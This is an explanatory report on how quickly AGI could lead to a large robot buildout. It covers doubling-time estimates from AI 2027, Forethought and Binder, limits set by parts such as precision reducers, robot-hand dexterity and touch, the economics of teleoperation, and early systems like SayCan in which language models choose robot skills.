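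Robot hands have improved quickly too, though from a lower level. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, expecting the hardest to take a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Physical Intelligence's robot completed 11 of them within months. Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He adds that these robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. In *Robots are finally folding towels* (December 2026), DeGeurin still called folding a single towel one of the trickiest tasks robots had taken on.

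### What the paradox can predict

Evolutionary age alone doesn't explain the order of these advances. Animals walked on legs hundreds of millions of years before anyone used a tool, so by that account walking should have been harder for engineers to reproduce than using a key, but robots learned to walk well first. The availability of practice explains the order better, because simulators can provide endless walking practice but model soft cloth and fingertip contact less well. Erdil's version of the paradox allows for this, since he expects earlier automation where AI can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Physical Intelligence likewise treats the paradox largely as a statement about scarce data.

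Robots can fail at a task even when they move well enough to do it. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested policies on picking up objects by a particular part. The success rate roughly doubled when a grasp on any part counted, so the robots could often grasp the object but chose the wrong place to hold it. Better reasoning could fix many such errors without better motor skill.

Moravec's own forecasts show that his paradox is little help in predicting dates. In 1991 he expected general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals to arrive between 2000 and 2010, and robots that reason like people to follow in the 2030s. He also thought reasoning programs would need robots to supply them with an organised picture of the world. Instead, AI models learned about the world from text and images, and robots now get that knowledge from the models.

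The paradox is a reasonable guide to which abilities may come first. An AI that sets a record in mathematics may still be unable to control a robot hand. But the paradox doesn't specify how long robots that can do physical work would lag behind AI that can do research. Its evidence comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, in limited numbers and at human speed.

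## Scenarios and growth estimates for a fast robot buildout

Several writers have estimated how fast the number of robots could grow once AI was good enough to design and run them. They mostly assume that AI can control the robots well, and calculate how long it would then take to build millions or billions of them.

### A million robots a month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario with a very fast robot buildout. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company has a superintelligence by December 2027. During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs move there to build factories, and the AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

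This is AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work under step-by-step instructions from AI. It lets the buildout begin before there are many capable robots. Existing factories switch to making robots, which help build better factories, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

A robot doubling time is how long a robot-run industry takes to double its number of robots. By one estimate, the zones' economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it could buy materials and machines from outside.

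An appendix to *AI 2027* supports this with a rough calculation. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year, which together weigh about 1.5 million tons. Judging by the weight of the Empire State Building, the factory probably weighs well under a million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But the calculation leaves out the companies that supply the plant's steel, chips and machine tools, whose mills and workshops would have to double too. It also counts output in cars, which don't provide the buildings and machines needed for a second factory.

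The paper also mentions that some plants and insects double in weeks, so machines might eventually double in much less than a year. Its rough guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that superintelligent AI could convert factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War.

They have since changed their dates several times. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would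 rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

If everything in the scenario slipped by that proportion, the zones would reach a million robots a month between spring 2029 and summer 2030. But factories needn't slip by the same proportion as software. The group's forecasting model leaves out the automation of hardware research, so these revisions affect when a buildout might start but hardly affect how fast it would go. The group seems to have kept its view of the speed. In the AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence by ten years, yet the economy still roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

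### What a doubling time implies

If a stock of N₀ robots doubles every T years, then after t years there are

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

robots. Growing from 10,000 robots to a billion takes 16.6 doublings, which is 16.6 years if T is one year. Starting from 12 million, which is a year's output at a million a month, it takes only 6.4 years.

The ten-year difference comes entirely from the starting stock. Converting existing factories therefore saves about ten years of robots building robots, and it depends on industries people have already built.

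Differences in the starting stock also explain some apparent disagreements. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy Lee expects that getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion good robots will take 10 to 20 years. Growing from 10,000 robots to a billion in that time requires a doubling time of about 7 to 14 months, even though the forecast sounds far slower than *AI 2027*. Lee could accept a one-year doubling time and still expect robots to spread ten years later than someone who counts on a quick start from converted car plants.

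### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar divide the buildout into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In the first stage, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace those workers in factories that make more robots, and in the third, much smaller machines do the building.

In the stage with human workers, AI would watch people work through phones and other sensors, advise each of them in real time, and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

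- Ordinary workers would become about twice as productive, closer to the best ones.
- Ordinary firms would become about three times as productive, like the top firms in their industry.
- The number of manual workers would double, because people who had lost office jobs would switch to physical work.

The product is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded to an estimated tenfold rise in physical output. AI needs only cognitive ability at this stage, so it could greatly increase physical production even if robotics remained unsolved.

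Economists have measured the productivity gaps between workers and between firms, but nobody has shown that AI advice would close them. A top firm may have better machines or a better product, which advice can't supply quickly. The gains also overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they hire top workers. Doubling the number of workers doubles output only if they all have enough tools and materials. If each of the three gains were 1.5-fold, output would rise 3.4-fold. That would still be an enormous increase, but robots would have to do more of the work.

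Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of the robot factories in two ways. One starts from physical capital (buildings, machines and other equipment). In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value. At that rate, they take about two years to produce value equal to their capital. Two years is too optimistic because human labour accounts for roughly half of the cost, but they think automated factories could more than make up for this by running day and night. They then suppose that management by superhuman AI would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

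The two-year figure comes from data, but the further speed-up is a guess. The $2.6 trillion also includes goods such as bread and shampoo, which are no use for building a robot factory.

The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock would do three times as much, and if it also worked twice as productively as the average person, its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

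Davidson and Hadshar consider this too simple. Today's price spreads the cost of the factory over perhaps ten years of production, but an industry that doubled every year would need new factories for each year's growth, so factory costs would add about ten times as much to the cost of each robot. Building factories in weeks would raise the cost further. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers might then halve it, bringing it back to about a year or less.

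The authors trust this method less than the one based on capital. It values each robot's work at today's wages, which would presumably fall if robots became plentiful. They also write in their appendix that the first doubling would take "a few years", so the one-year figure is best read as a rough central guess.

The final stage relies on analogies with living things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface per gram through which to absorb material. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore take days or weeks as the shortest time in which machines might ever double. These examples show that physics allows fast copying, but an industrial replicator, unlike a fruit fly, would have to make everything else in a modern economy, directly or indirectly, as well as copies of itself.

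### How Wright's law speeds up growth

If robots and factories never improved, the doubling time would stay the same. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to shrink because of Wright's law, under which the cost per unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

If it takes k doublings to halve the cost, the cost after n doublings is

C(n) = C₀ × 2^(−n/k)

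Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving the cost of making robots lets them multiply twice as fast, so the doubling time shrinks by the same formula. They lack good data on robots, so they use data from other industries. The value of k is about 3 for the whole economy, between 1 and 10 for chemicals, and only 0.2 for computer chips, which they treat as an outlier. They settle on a range of 1 to 5 for robots.

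With a first doubling time of one year and k = 3, going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes about five years, instead of the 16.6 years calculated earlier. It takes seven years with k = 5 and two years with k = 1.

The later doublings are hard to believe. With k = 3, the sixteenth doubling would take the world from about 330 million robots to 655 million in 11 days. Experience curves describe cost, and cheaper production isn't always faster. New concrete, for example, takes about four weeks to reach its intended strength, however little it costs to pour. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and delay everything else.

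A superintelligence might learn more than people do from each robot it builds, and some expect this to make the curve steeper. Davidson has replied that it would give a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, it would learn as much from 10 million robots as people would from 100 million, which is like starting 3.3 doublings further along the same curve. With k = 3, the doubling time would fall once, by slightly more than half, and then shrink at the old rate.

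The reply assumes that AI's advantage per robot stays at about ten times. The advantage could grow if people ran out of ideas while AI kept finding them, or if AI got better at experimenting over time. For example, an engineer who understands the physics can build a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, while earlier builders might have failed a thousand times first. Davidson accepts that such gains could look like a permanently steeper curve. Any estimate of the slope is a guess, because nobody has data on how a superintelligence learns from manufacturing.

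### An estimate from what industries buy from each other

Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, avoids some of these problems by looking at the economy one industry at a time. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he uses American input-output tables, which record how much each of 398 industries buys from every other. He also uses other government data on how much equipment each industry has, how quickly that equipment wears out, and how many hours a week plants run.

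Binder then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. This is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. In simplified form, it is the largest g for which the industries' outputs x can satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g.

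The calculation is easy with only one industry. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment, and requires 60 cents' worth of equipment to be in place. That leaves 40 cents to invest, so the industry can grow at a rate of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67 a year, which doubles it in just over a year.

The real economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because there would be nobody to staff a flood of new factories. Robots would remove the shortage of workers. Binder adds the other costs one by one. These are the resulting doubling times in years:

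| Costs included so far | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---:|---:|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Time to build and install equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Growth depends surprisingly little on the price of robots. Binder assumes $30,000 for a robot body. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times the computing power, the doubling time with today's plant hours would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1. Most of the cost of growth is in buildings, machinery and metals, which the economy would need whether people or robots did the work.

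Binder holds technology fixed, apart from whatever makes full automation possible, so factories in his model use the same amounts of steel and electricity per product as they did in 2017. This makes the estimate cautious in one respect, since AI would probably find better methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he allows for cheaper production processes and gets a central estimate of four to eight months.

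The estimate rests on a much less cautious assumption about robots. Binder acknowledges that current humanoids may lack dexterity and intelligence, but says these problems would be "straightforwardly solvable" with advanced AI. The growth rate can't help answer whether they would be, which is the main question about AGI and robotics, because it assumes they would. A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) on a forum made a similar objection, that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

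### Why the first robots take years

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AGI arrived, and two more years to double again. This is a much slower start than doubling every year, which would make an economy 16 times as large after four years. He expects robot production to go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

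The delay arises because today's economy produces the wrong mix of goods for fast growth. Machinery is about 1% of American output, but it would be 17% in an economy growing as fast as possible. Basic metals would have to rise from 0.6% to nearly 7% of output, and construction from 5% to 20%. Restaurants and hospitals contribute little to making lathes. The machines that make lathes are also in short supply, so the economy has to build those first.

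Electricity supply is also slow to expand, in this case because the industry is already large and new power stations need a lot of equipment. A country could multiply its robot production many times over by converting a few car plants, but converting a few factories wouldn't be enough to double its electricity supply.

Investors would compete for the same machinery and builders, so Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. More people might work in factories during this period. This is consistent with the other two accounts, in which AI directs human workers, although Binder's growth rates don't depend on better instructions making people more productive.

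Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people whose other tasks had been automated could do the remaining ones. He thinks AI would probably have automated those too by then. His argument is strong if the remaining tasks are easy to learn, but weaker if they require years of training. A laid-off accountant couldn't start repairing unfamiliar high-voltage equipment within a month, for example. If one task in five remained, production could grow only fivefold, or a little over two doublings, before reaching the limit.

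### Why human-shaped robots may be a poor choice

Much of this arithmetic is based on humanoids, which may be the wrong robots to build. Critics of *AI 2027* point out that there are already billions of people, who have that body shape and can follow instructions. A robot designed from scratch might have long extendable arms, or four legs with wheels for feet. For many jobs it wouldn't need legs.

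Binder agrees that humanoids are probably not the most efficient option. To automate deliveries, for example, a company would do better to build a self-driving van than a humanoid to drive an ordinary one. A company can also attach a tool directly to a robot arm, with no need for a hand. He uses humanoids in his calculation because a good enough one could clearly do a person's job, and better designs could only make growth faster.

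Factories, stairs and tools already suit human bodies, so Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoid. It expects other shapes to take over once engineers redesign the workplaces. A single humanoid design could also switch between many jobs, which might appeal to a company that could mass-produce only one or two designs.

What a production figure means depends on the type of robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, but 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. The world already makes more than two million robots a month that can clean a floor, but making even one million a month that could do a builder's job would be an extraordinary achievement.

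### Which inputs come from data

The estimates agree on a first doubling time of roughly a year, but each depends on assumptions that nobody has tested.

| Estimate | Main data | Main assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Output of a car factory | A whole robot economy could match one factory | About a year |
| Forethought, from capital | Output and capital of US manufacturers | AI management speeds up growth two to four times | A year or less |
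| Forethought, from payback | Wages and current robot prices | A robot does as much as six labourers | A year or less |
| Binder | Purchases, equipment and wear in 398 industries | Robots can replace every worker | 0.8 to 3 years |

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors influenced one another. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the method based on capital, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. *AI 2027* refers readers to Forethought's analysis and basically agrees with it.

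Denain and Rivière offer a useful check because they start from factories and components and assume that ordinary people manage everything. If robots became good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

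*AI 2027* describes robot production reaching 12 million a year within about a year of superintelligence. If most of those were humanoids, AI would have to do in one year slightly more than Denain and Rivière think plausible in three. This may still be possible, since they estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would need only about 20 very large factories and perhaps 80,000 to 160,000 people to build and run them. But a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China, even with unlimited money, and often more than two years in the West. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. A single year therefore leaves time for about one round of building, with little time to fix mistakes.

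### If robots double more slowly, or one part runs short

Binder estimates a doubling time of three years if plants keep today's hours and some output goes to consumption. At that rate, going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes 50 years, and going from 12 million takes 19. An economy that doubled every three years would still grow several times faster than any large economy does today. AGI could therefore transform industry while people still wait decades for a robot at home.

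Wear has a similar effect. Suppose factories could double the number of robots in a year if none wore out. Doubling would take 1.4 years if a fifth of all robots wore out each year, and 3.6 years if half did. Binder's tables include wear, but the simple payback calculation doesn't. For a new kind of robot, nobody will know the true rate of wear until many have worked for years.

The formula also fails if one essential part can't keep up. The number of robots a year that the supply of parts allows is

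min(S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, …)

where S is the yearly supply of each part and a is how many of that part a robot needs. For humanoids, the scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers of the right kind a year, and that a simple humanoid needs six. That allows 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry gets any.

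If humanoid production doubled every year from 16,000, it would reach the limit set by the supply of reducers, 500,000 a year, in about five years. Without more reducers, production would stay at that level, and making a billion robots would take 2,000 years.

Denain and Rivière expect reducer production to grow. Current plans could quadruple it by 2030, and very high demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Making reducers requires great precision but not the clean rooms that chip factories need. More dexterous hands would worsen the shortage, though, because some designs have dozens of actuators per hand and could triple the number of reducers a robot needs.

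Binder's tables can't show a shortage like this because they combine millions of products into 398 industries, which makes a scarce gearbox a tiny part of a much larger total. They are better evidence that output of steel, power and machinery could grow quickly than that output of every part in a particular robot could. Engineers might get around a shortage by redesigning the robot, for example by replacing a human-like hand with a simple gripper, which needs far fewer gearboxes.

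## What existing robot bodies could do under better control

Binder's growth estimates assume that robots can replace every worker. In July 2026 he examined that assumption in another part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he asked whether people would know what machines to build once AGI could control them. If today's robot bodies are nearly good enough, AI would mainly have to learn to operate them; otherwise, someone would have to invent better ones first.

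### How much of the work needs hands

Binder used his input-output tables to work out which occupations an economy would need if it mostly built more robots and factories. Such an economy would employ many people in heavy-industry trades, but almost no waiters, doctors or teachers. He then used O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into work activities. He weighted each activity by the number of people who do it, and sorted the activities by what a company would need to automate them.

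| What the activity involves | Share of the work |
|---|---:|
| Nothing physical: a remote worker could do it, or robots would make it unnecessary | Just over half |
| Operating a machine such as a car or crane | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring or inspecting | 8% |
| Moving around and handling things | 33% |

Most of the remote work is paperwork, routine data collection and coordination. A crane driver supplies perception and control signals, and Binder thinks an AI could supply both if the crane had enough sensors. Fixed instruments could do most of the inspection, and a cheap drone or four-legged robot could carry sensors to the remaining places.

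The tables, the list of activities and the numbers of workers are data, but the sorting is Binder's judgement. The activities are also weighted by how many people do them, not by how many hours they take. An electrician who spends one hour a day on paperwork and seven pulling cable counts once towards each activity. If manual activities usually take up more of the day than paperwork does, more than a third of working hours would need hands.

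The result also applies only to an economy built for growth. Robots that could do all of this work might still be unable to bathe a patient or look after a toddler.

About half of the manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoor field work such as construction, and 18% is maintenance and repair. Binder considers factories the easiest to automate because engineers control the surroundings. Industrial arms are already stronger and more precise than people, but companies often pay engineers several times the price of an arm to plan its movements. An AGI could plan the movements itself and change the plan when a part arrived in the wrong place.

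Construction sites are less predictable, but much of the work doesn't require precision, and excavators and cranes already do the heavy work. Nobody sells a general-purpose construction robot because, according to Binder, it would have stood idle without a capable controller. Repair is harder still, because every breakdown is different and the faulty part is often in a cramped space.

Binder guesses that if companies had to automate everything today, they would fail at a few percent of the tasks and could automate a larger share only awkwardly. That figure doesn't come from the O*NET data. He says a rigorous study of construction would grade each task from "already demonstrated" to "truly hard", and that he hasn't done this.

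### Putting a person at the controls

Teleoperation is a more direct test of a robot's body. If a person can do a task by operating the robot remotely, its body is good enough for that task, and it only lacks the control to do the task alone. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

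He also gives a household example, in which an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO, a $20,000 humanoid made by 1X, as it loaded a dishwasher, fetched a bottle from a fridge and folded laundry. A robot running on its own software might fail to fold an unfamiliar shirt, even though a body that can fold one shirt can presumably fold others.

When a teleoperated robot fails, the fault may lie in the controls rather than the body. *DexDirect* (2026) compared three ways of controlling a robot, giving each the same amount of time. Participants completed 28 successful demonstrations with one method, 151 with another, and 481 when they guided the arm directly by hand. With the least productive method, no attempts at typing on a keyboard succeeded, partly because the robot responded too late for a quick press and release. With direct guidance, 71% of typing attempts succeeded.

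Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, compared teleoperation with ordinary manual work on ten tasks, with 40 attempts at each task by each method. In one method, the operator used a virtual-reality headset. In another, the operator moved a pair of small "leader" arms that the robot copied, while software trained on earlier successes and failures made risky movements harder to push through. These are some of the average times, with the number of successes in brackets:

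| Task | By hand | Virtual reality | Leader arms with assistance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Take a pen from a holder and uncap it | 7 s (40) | 52 s (33) | 31 s (40) |
| Pour water between cups | 12 s (40) | 104 s (34) | 78 s (40) |
| Fold a towel | 22 s (40) | 234 s (31) | 157 s (39) |
| Pick up a spoon | 19 s (40) | 328 s (28) | 174 s (38) |
| Scoop salt into a cup | 9 s (40) | 67 s (31) | 37 s (40) |

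Across all ten tasks, the success rate was 77% with virtual reality and over 98% with the assisted arms, close to the 99% that people achieved by hand. Better control alone removed nearly all of the failures. But the ten tasks together still took about six times as long with the assisted arms as by hand, and about 11 times as long with virtual reality.

Some of that slowness comes from the operator's inexperience and poor view of the work. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people moved an eye-surgery instrument by hand or through a robot. By the fourth attempt, the median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 through the robot, and the gap had been shrinking by about 27 seconds per attempt. But the instrument's speed through the robot didn't detectably catch up with its speed by hand, so practice may not remove the whole difference.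 An AI connected directly to the robot's sensors and motors might avoid some of these delays, but such experiments can't show how many.

The demonstrations also leave out many kinds of work. Binder found few examples of general-purpose robots using tools or exerting much force, and none of humanoids digging or using power tools. He isn't sure whether this is because the robots can't do these things or because researchers haven't been interested. The arms in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues could carry only 3.5 kg each. Videos of household robots are often choreographed, and even 40 successful attempts can't show whether a hand would survive a year of shifts. Figure's forearm problems at BMW emerged over more than 1,250 hours of work.

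Teleoperation can show that a body is good enough, but an AGI would still have to control it as well as a person does. A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that this should be easy for a very capable AI, because people learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within hours. The argument is weaker under narrower definitions of AGI, which an AI could meet without being able to control a robot well.

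### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, thinks better control won't be enough for today's humanoids to match people at manual work. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect them to do so within decades. He has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't make humanoids.

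His main evidence is the human sense of touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Different nerve endings detect gentle pressure, stretching of the skin, and the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other receptors in the muscles and tendons detect how far the muscles have stretched and how hard they are pulling.

In an experiment by Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long. She dropped a match, couldn't pick it up from the table, and fumbled with another before lighting it, even though she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

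Robot hands have far fewer touch sensors than human hands. A comparison quoted in Inference Magazine mentions one robot hand with 17 and another, from the Chinese company Unitree, with 94. Sensor counts are a crude measure, since one good sensor may be worth many poor ones, but a gap of more than a hundredfold probably still matters.

Brooks also argues that robots are learning from the wrong data. Neural networks learned to recognise speech and images after engineers had spent decades finding ways to record those signals and keep the parts that matter to people. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. When he wrote in September 2025, Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids largely on videos of people working, which show finger movements but contain no touch data.

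Brooks's own example of language models counts against this. He admits that they became fluent without any experience of the things words refer to, which surprised him and most other researchers. Robots might learn to infer from video some of what people learn through touch. But language models had an enormous amount of text to learn from, and a mistake in a sentence doesn't cause physical damage.

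His claim is also narrower than his title suggests. In replies to readers, he says that ordinary cameras won't be enough, but that he isn't arguing against robots that use other kinds of sensor. Figure's third-generation robot already has fingertip sensors, and other groups are developing artificial skin. If touch is essential, robots will need new parts as well as better software.

### How strong robot hands are

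People can grip both hard and delicately, and engineers have struggled to build robot hands that can do both. In a comparison quoted by Inference Magazine, an average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kg and the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a well-known research hand, could carry 4 kg. The hand in *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) gripped with 25 newtons, compared with an average maximum of about 460 newtons for people.

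Torch-Hand, a much stronger hand, appeared in October 2026. *A fully articulated humanoid dexterous hand with human-level joint structure* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 21 independently driven joint movements and pushes with about 60 newtons at each of its four fingertips. Motors in the palm turn screws that move rigid links in the fingers, which avoids the friction and stretch of the artificial tendons in many other hands. Torch-Hand threaded a 0.35 mm nylon line through a 0.5 mm needle eye, used an electric drill, and pulled a nail out of a board with a claw hammer.

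Torch-Hand's measured grip was more than 100 newtons, several times that of the weaker research hand, but it may still be far below a person's. Torch-Hand also lifted a 40 kg dumbbell, but that doesn't measure its grip, because the screws lock the fingers in place once they have closed, so the hand can hold a load without the motors pulling.

These results suggest that a hand of roughly human size can be both strong and capable of fine movement. They provide less evidence about touch, because Li and colleagues have not yet added touch sensors across the hand. Li and colleagues also have not yet tested how long the hand lasts under heavy use, and building work would require it to withstand more than a month of hammering.

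### Hooks, numb fingers and redesigned workplaces

Binder agrees that robot hands are worse than human ones, but doubts that this matters much for industry. He argues that today's robot hands are already better than a split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers opened and closed by a cable. The hook has essentially no sense of touch, yet some people who have lost an arm use one to farm, weld and work in construction. People with permanently numb fingers learn to guide their hands by sight, and people with temporarily numb fingertips can still lift a glass filled to the brim without spilling it.

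These examples show that intelligence can make up for a poor hand, but not that it can do so at every task or at full speed. A farmer with one hook may also have a healthy hand, and can choose which jobs to do with each. The woman with numb fingers did light the match, which supports Binder, but taking four times as long on every job would matter in a factory.

One of Brooks's readers raised a similar objection, citing a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she still can't do everything other people can do with their hands. For example, he can reach into a pocket of his bag without looking, recognise the objects inside by feel, and pull out the one he wants. He added that many people without arms also live full lives, but they couldn't do factory jobs unless someone restructured the work.

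Binder proposes restructuring the work. Factories can bolt tools directly to robot arms and buy screwdriving stations that detect a crossed thread from the twisting force. Designers can add pins that guide parts into place and connectors that a simple gripper can join.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what robots are for. Brooks is criticising the plan to put humanoids into existing jobs without changing the workplace, while Binder wants to know whether machines of any shape could keep industry growing. Brooks does expect plenty of useful robots within 15 years, many with wheels, simple grippers or suction cups. Redesign would help most in new factories, and much less in a home or an old power station full of equipment installed by hand.

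### Why few companies hire remote operators

Companies rarely use teleoperated robots, even though many people in poor countries would accept low wages to drive a robot in a rich one. This suggests that today's robot bodies are too slow, fragile or clumsy to be worth using, even with people at the controls.

The usual reply is that a remote operator still has to be paid, so a company gains little by having someone do the work through a robot. Binder says remote control has been worthwhile only where a person couldn't be physically present. Companies also had little reason to develop general-purpose bodies when there was no AI to run them.

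But wages can't be the whole explanation. The Portugal News (2025) reports that operators in Manila earn $250–315 a month controlling robots in Japanese convenience stores, which is less than $2 an hour for full-time work. An American labourer earns about ten times as much.

The robots' slowness matters more. At the speed of the assisted arms in the ten-task experiment, replacing one labourer would take six operators and six robots. The six operators would together cost $1,500–1,890 a month, compared with about $3,300 for the labourer. The company would also have to buy and repair the robots. At the speed reached with virtual reality, the operators alone would cost about as much as the labourer.

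An AI could work around the clock and wouldn't need a wage. Even if it were no faster than the assisted operators, two robots running day and night could do about as much as one person on an eight-hour shift. The rarity of teleoperated robots is therefore good evidence that they are uneconomical with human operators, but only weak evidence that they would be with AI. The evidence would be stronger if the robots also broke down often, since AI control wouldn't remove the cost of repairs.

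Some Japanese convenience stores already combine autonomy with remote control. Robots made by the Tokyo company Telexistence restock drinks in more than 300 stores, and the South China Morning Post describes the robots as largely autonomous. According to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*, staff in Manila monitor the robots and occasionally use a headset to take control, for instance to recover a dropped can. One person can therefore look after several robots, which makes the slowness of remote control much less expensive.

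Other companies pay teleoperators mainly to produce training data. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee. His employer wants the recordings, so his job shows that the robot can pour coffee, but not that anyone would pay for a robot to do it.

### Cables and repairs by feel

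Binder's main exception in factories is routing floppy parts such as cables. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape the wires of a car's wire harness, but none can lay out a whole harness. Laboratory robots are only beginning to guide single wires into clamps. Cables move in ways that are hard to predict, and harnesses come in so many versions that low-wage labour has usually cost less than a specialised machine. Better predictions of how cables move could help existing robots do this work, and video models are improving at such predictions.

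It will probably take longer before robots can do repairs in places that nobody can see. A mechanic may have to find a connector behind a flange, or start a screw inside a cabinet, by touch alone. Cameras can't replace touch without a line of sight, and most grippers have very little tactile sensing. Brooks's argument is strongest for this kind of work, and Binder largely accepts it.

Repairs can also take a lot of force. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and a light robot also can't push as hard without bracing. Binder suggests that the robot could clamp itself to the equipment or to a heavy wheeled weight. This seems much easier than building a hand that can feel.

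Installation, maintenance and repair make up about 6% of all the labour in Binder's analysis, and only part of that work is done by feel. Companies could reduce that part by swapping out whole faulty modules and repairing them on a bench, as airlines and data centres often do. Old equipment not designed for this would still need people, or have to wait until its owners replaced it.

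## Experiments in which language models write rewards, plans and control code

Even when a robot's body is good enough for a job, someone still has to produce the control policy. Since 2022, researchers have tested how much of that work a language model can do. A model can choose which of the robot's existing skills to use next, write a program that calls ready-made functions for seeing and moving, or write the reward function for reinforcement learning.

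### Choosing among skills the robot already has

If someone asks a language model for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that can't operate one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, avoided this problem with SayCan, a system for a wheeled robot with one arm in a Google office kitchen. SayCan limits the language model to a list of skills that the robot has already learned, such as finding a sponge or picking it up. It gives each skill a score:

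score = P(useful) × P(success)

The language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a sensible next step. A separate neural network uses the camera image to estimate how likely the skill is to succeed now. SayCan multiplies the two estimates. If no sponge is in view, picking one up might score 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and finding one 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the robot looks for a sponge first. SayCan then adds the chosen step to the model's text and repeats the process until the model chooses "done".

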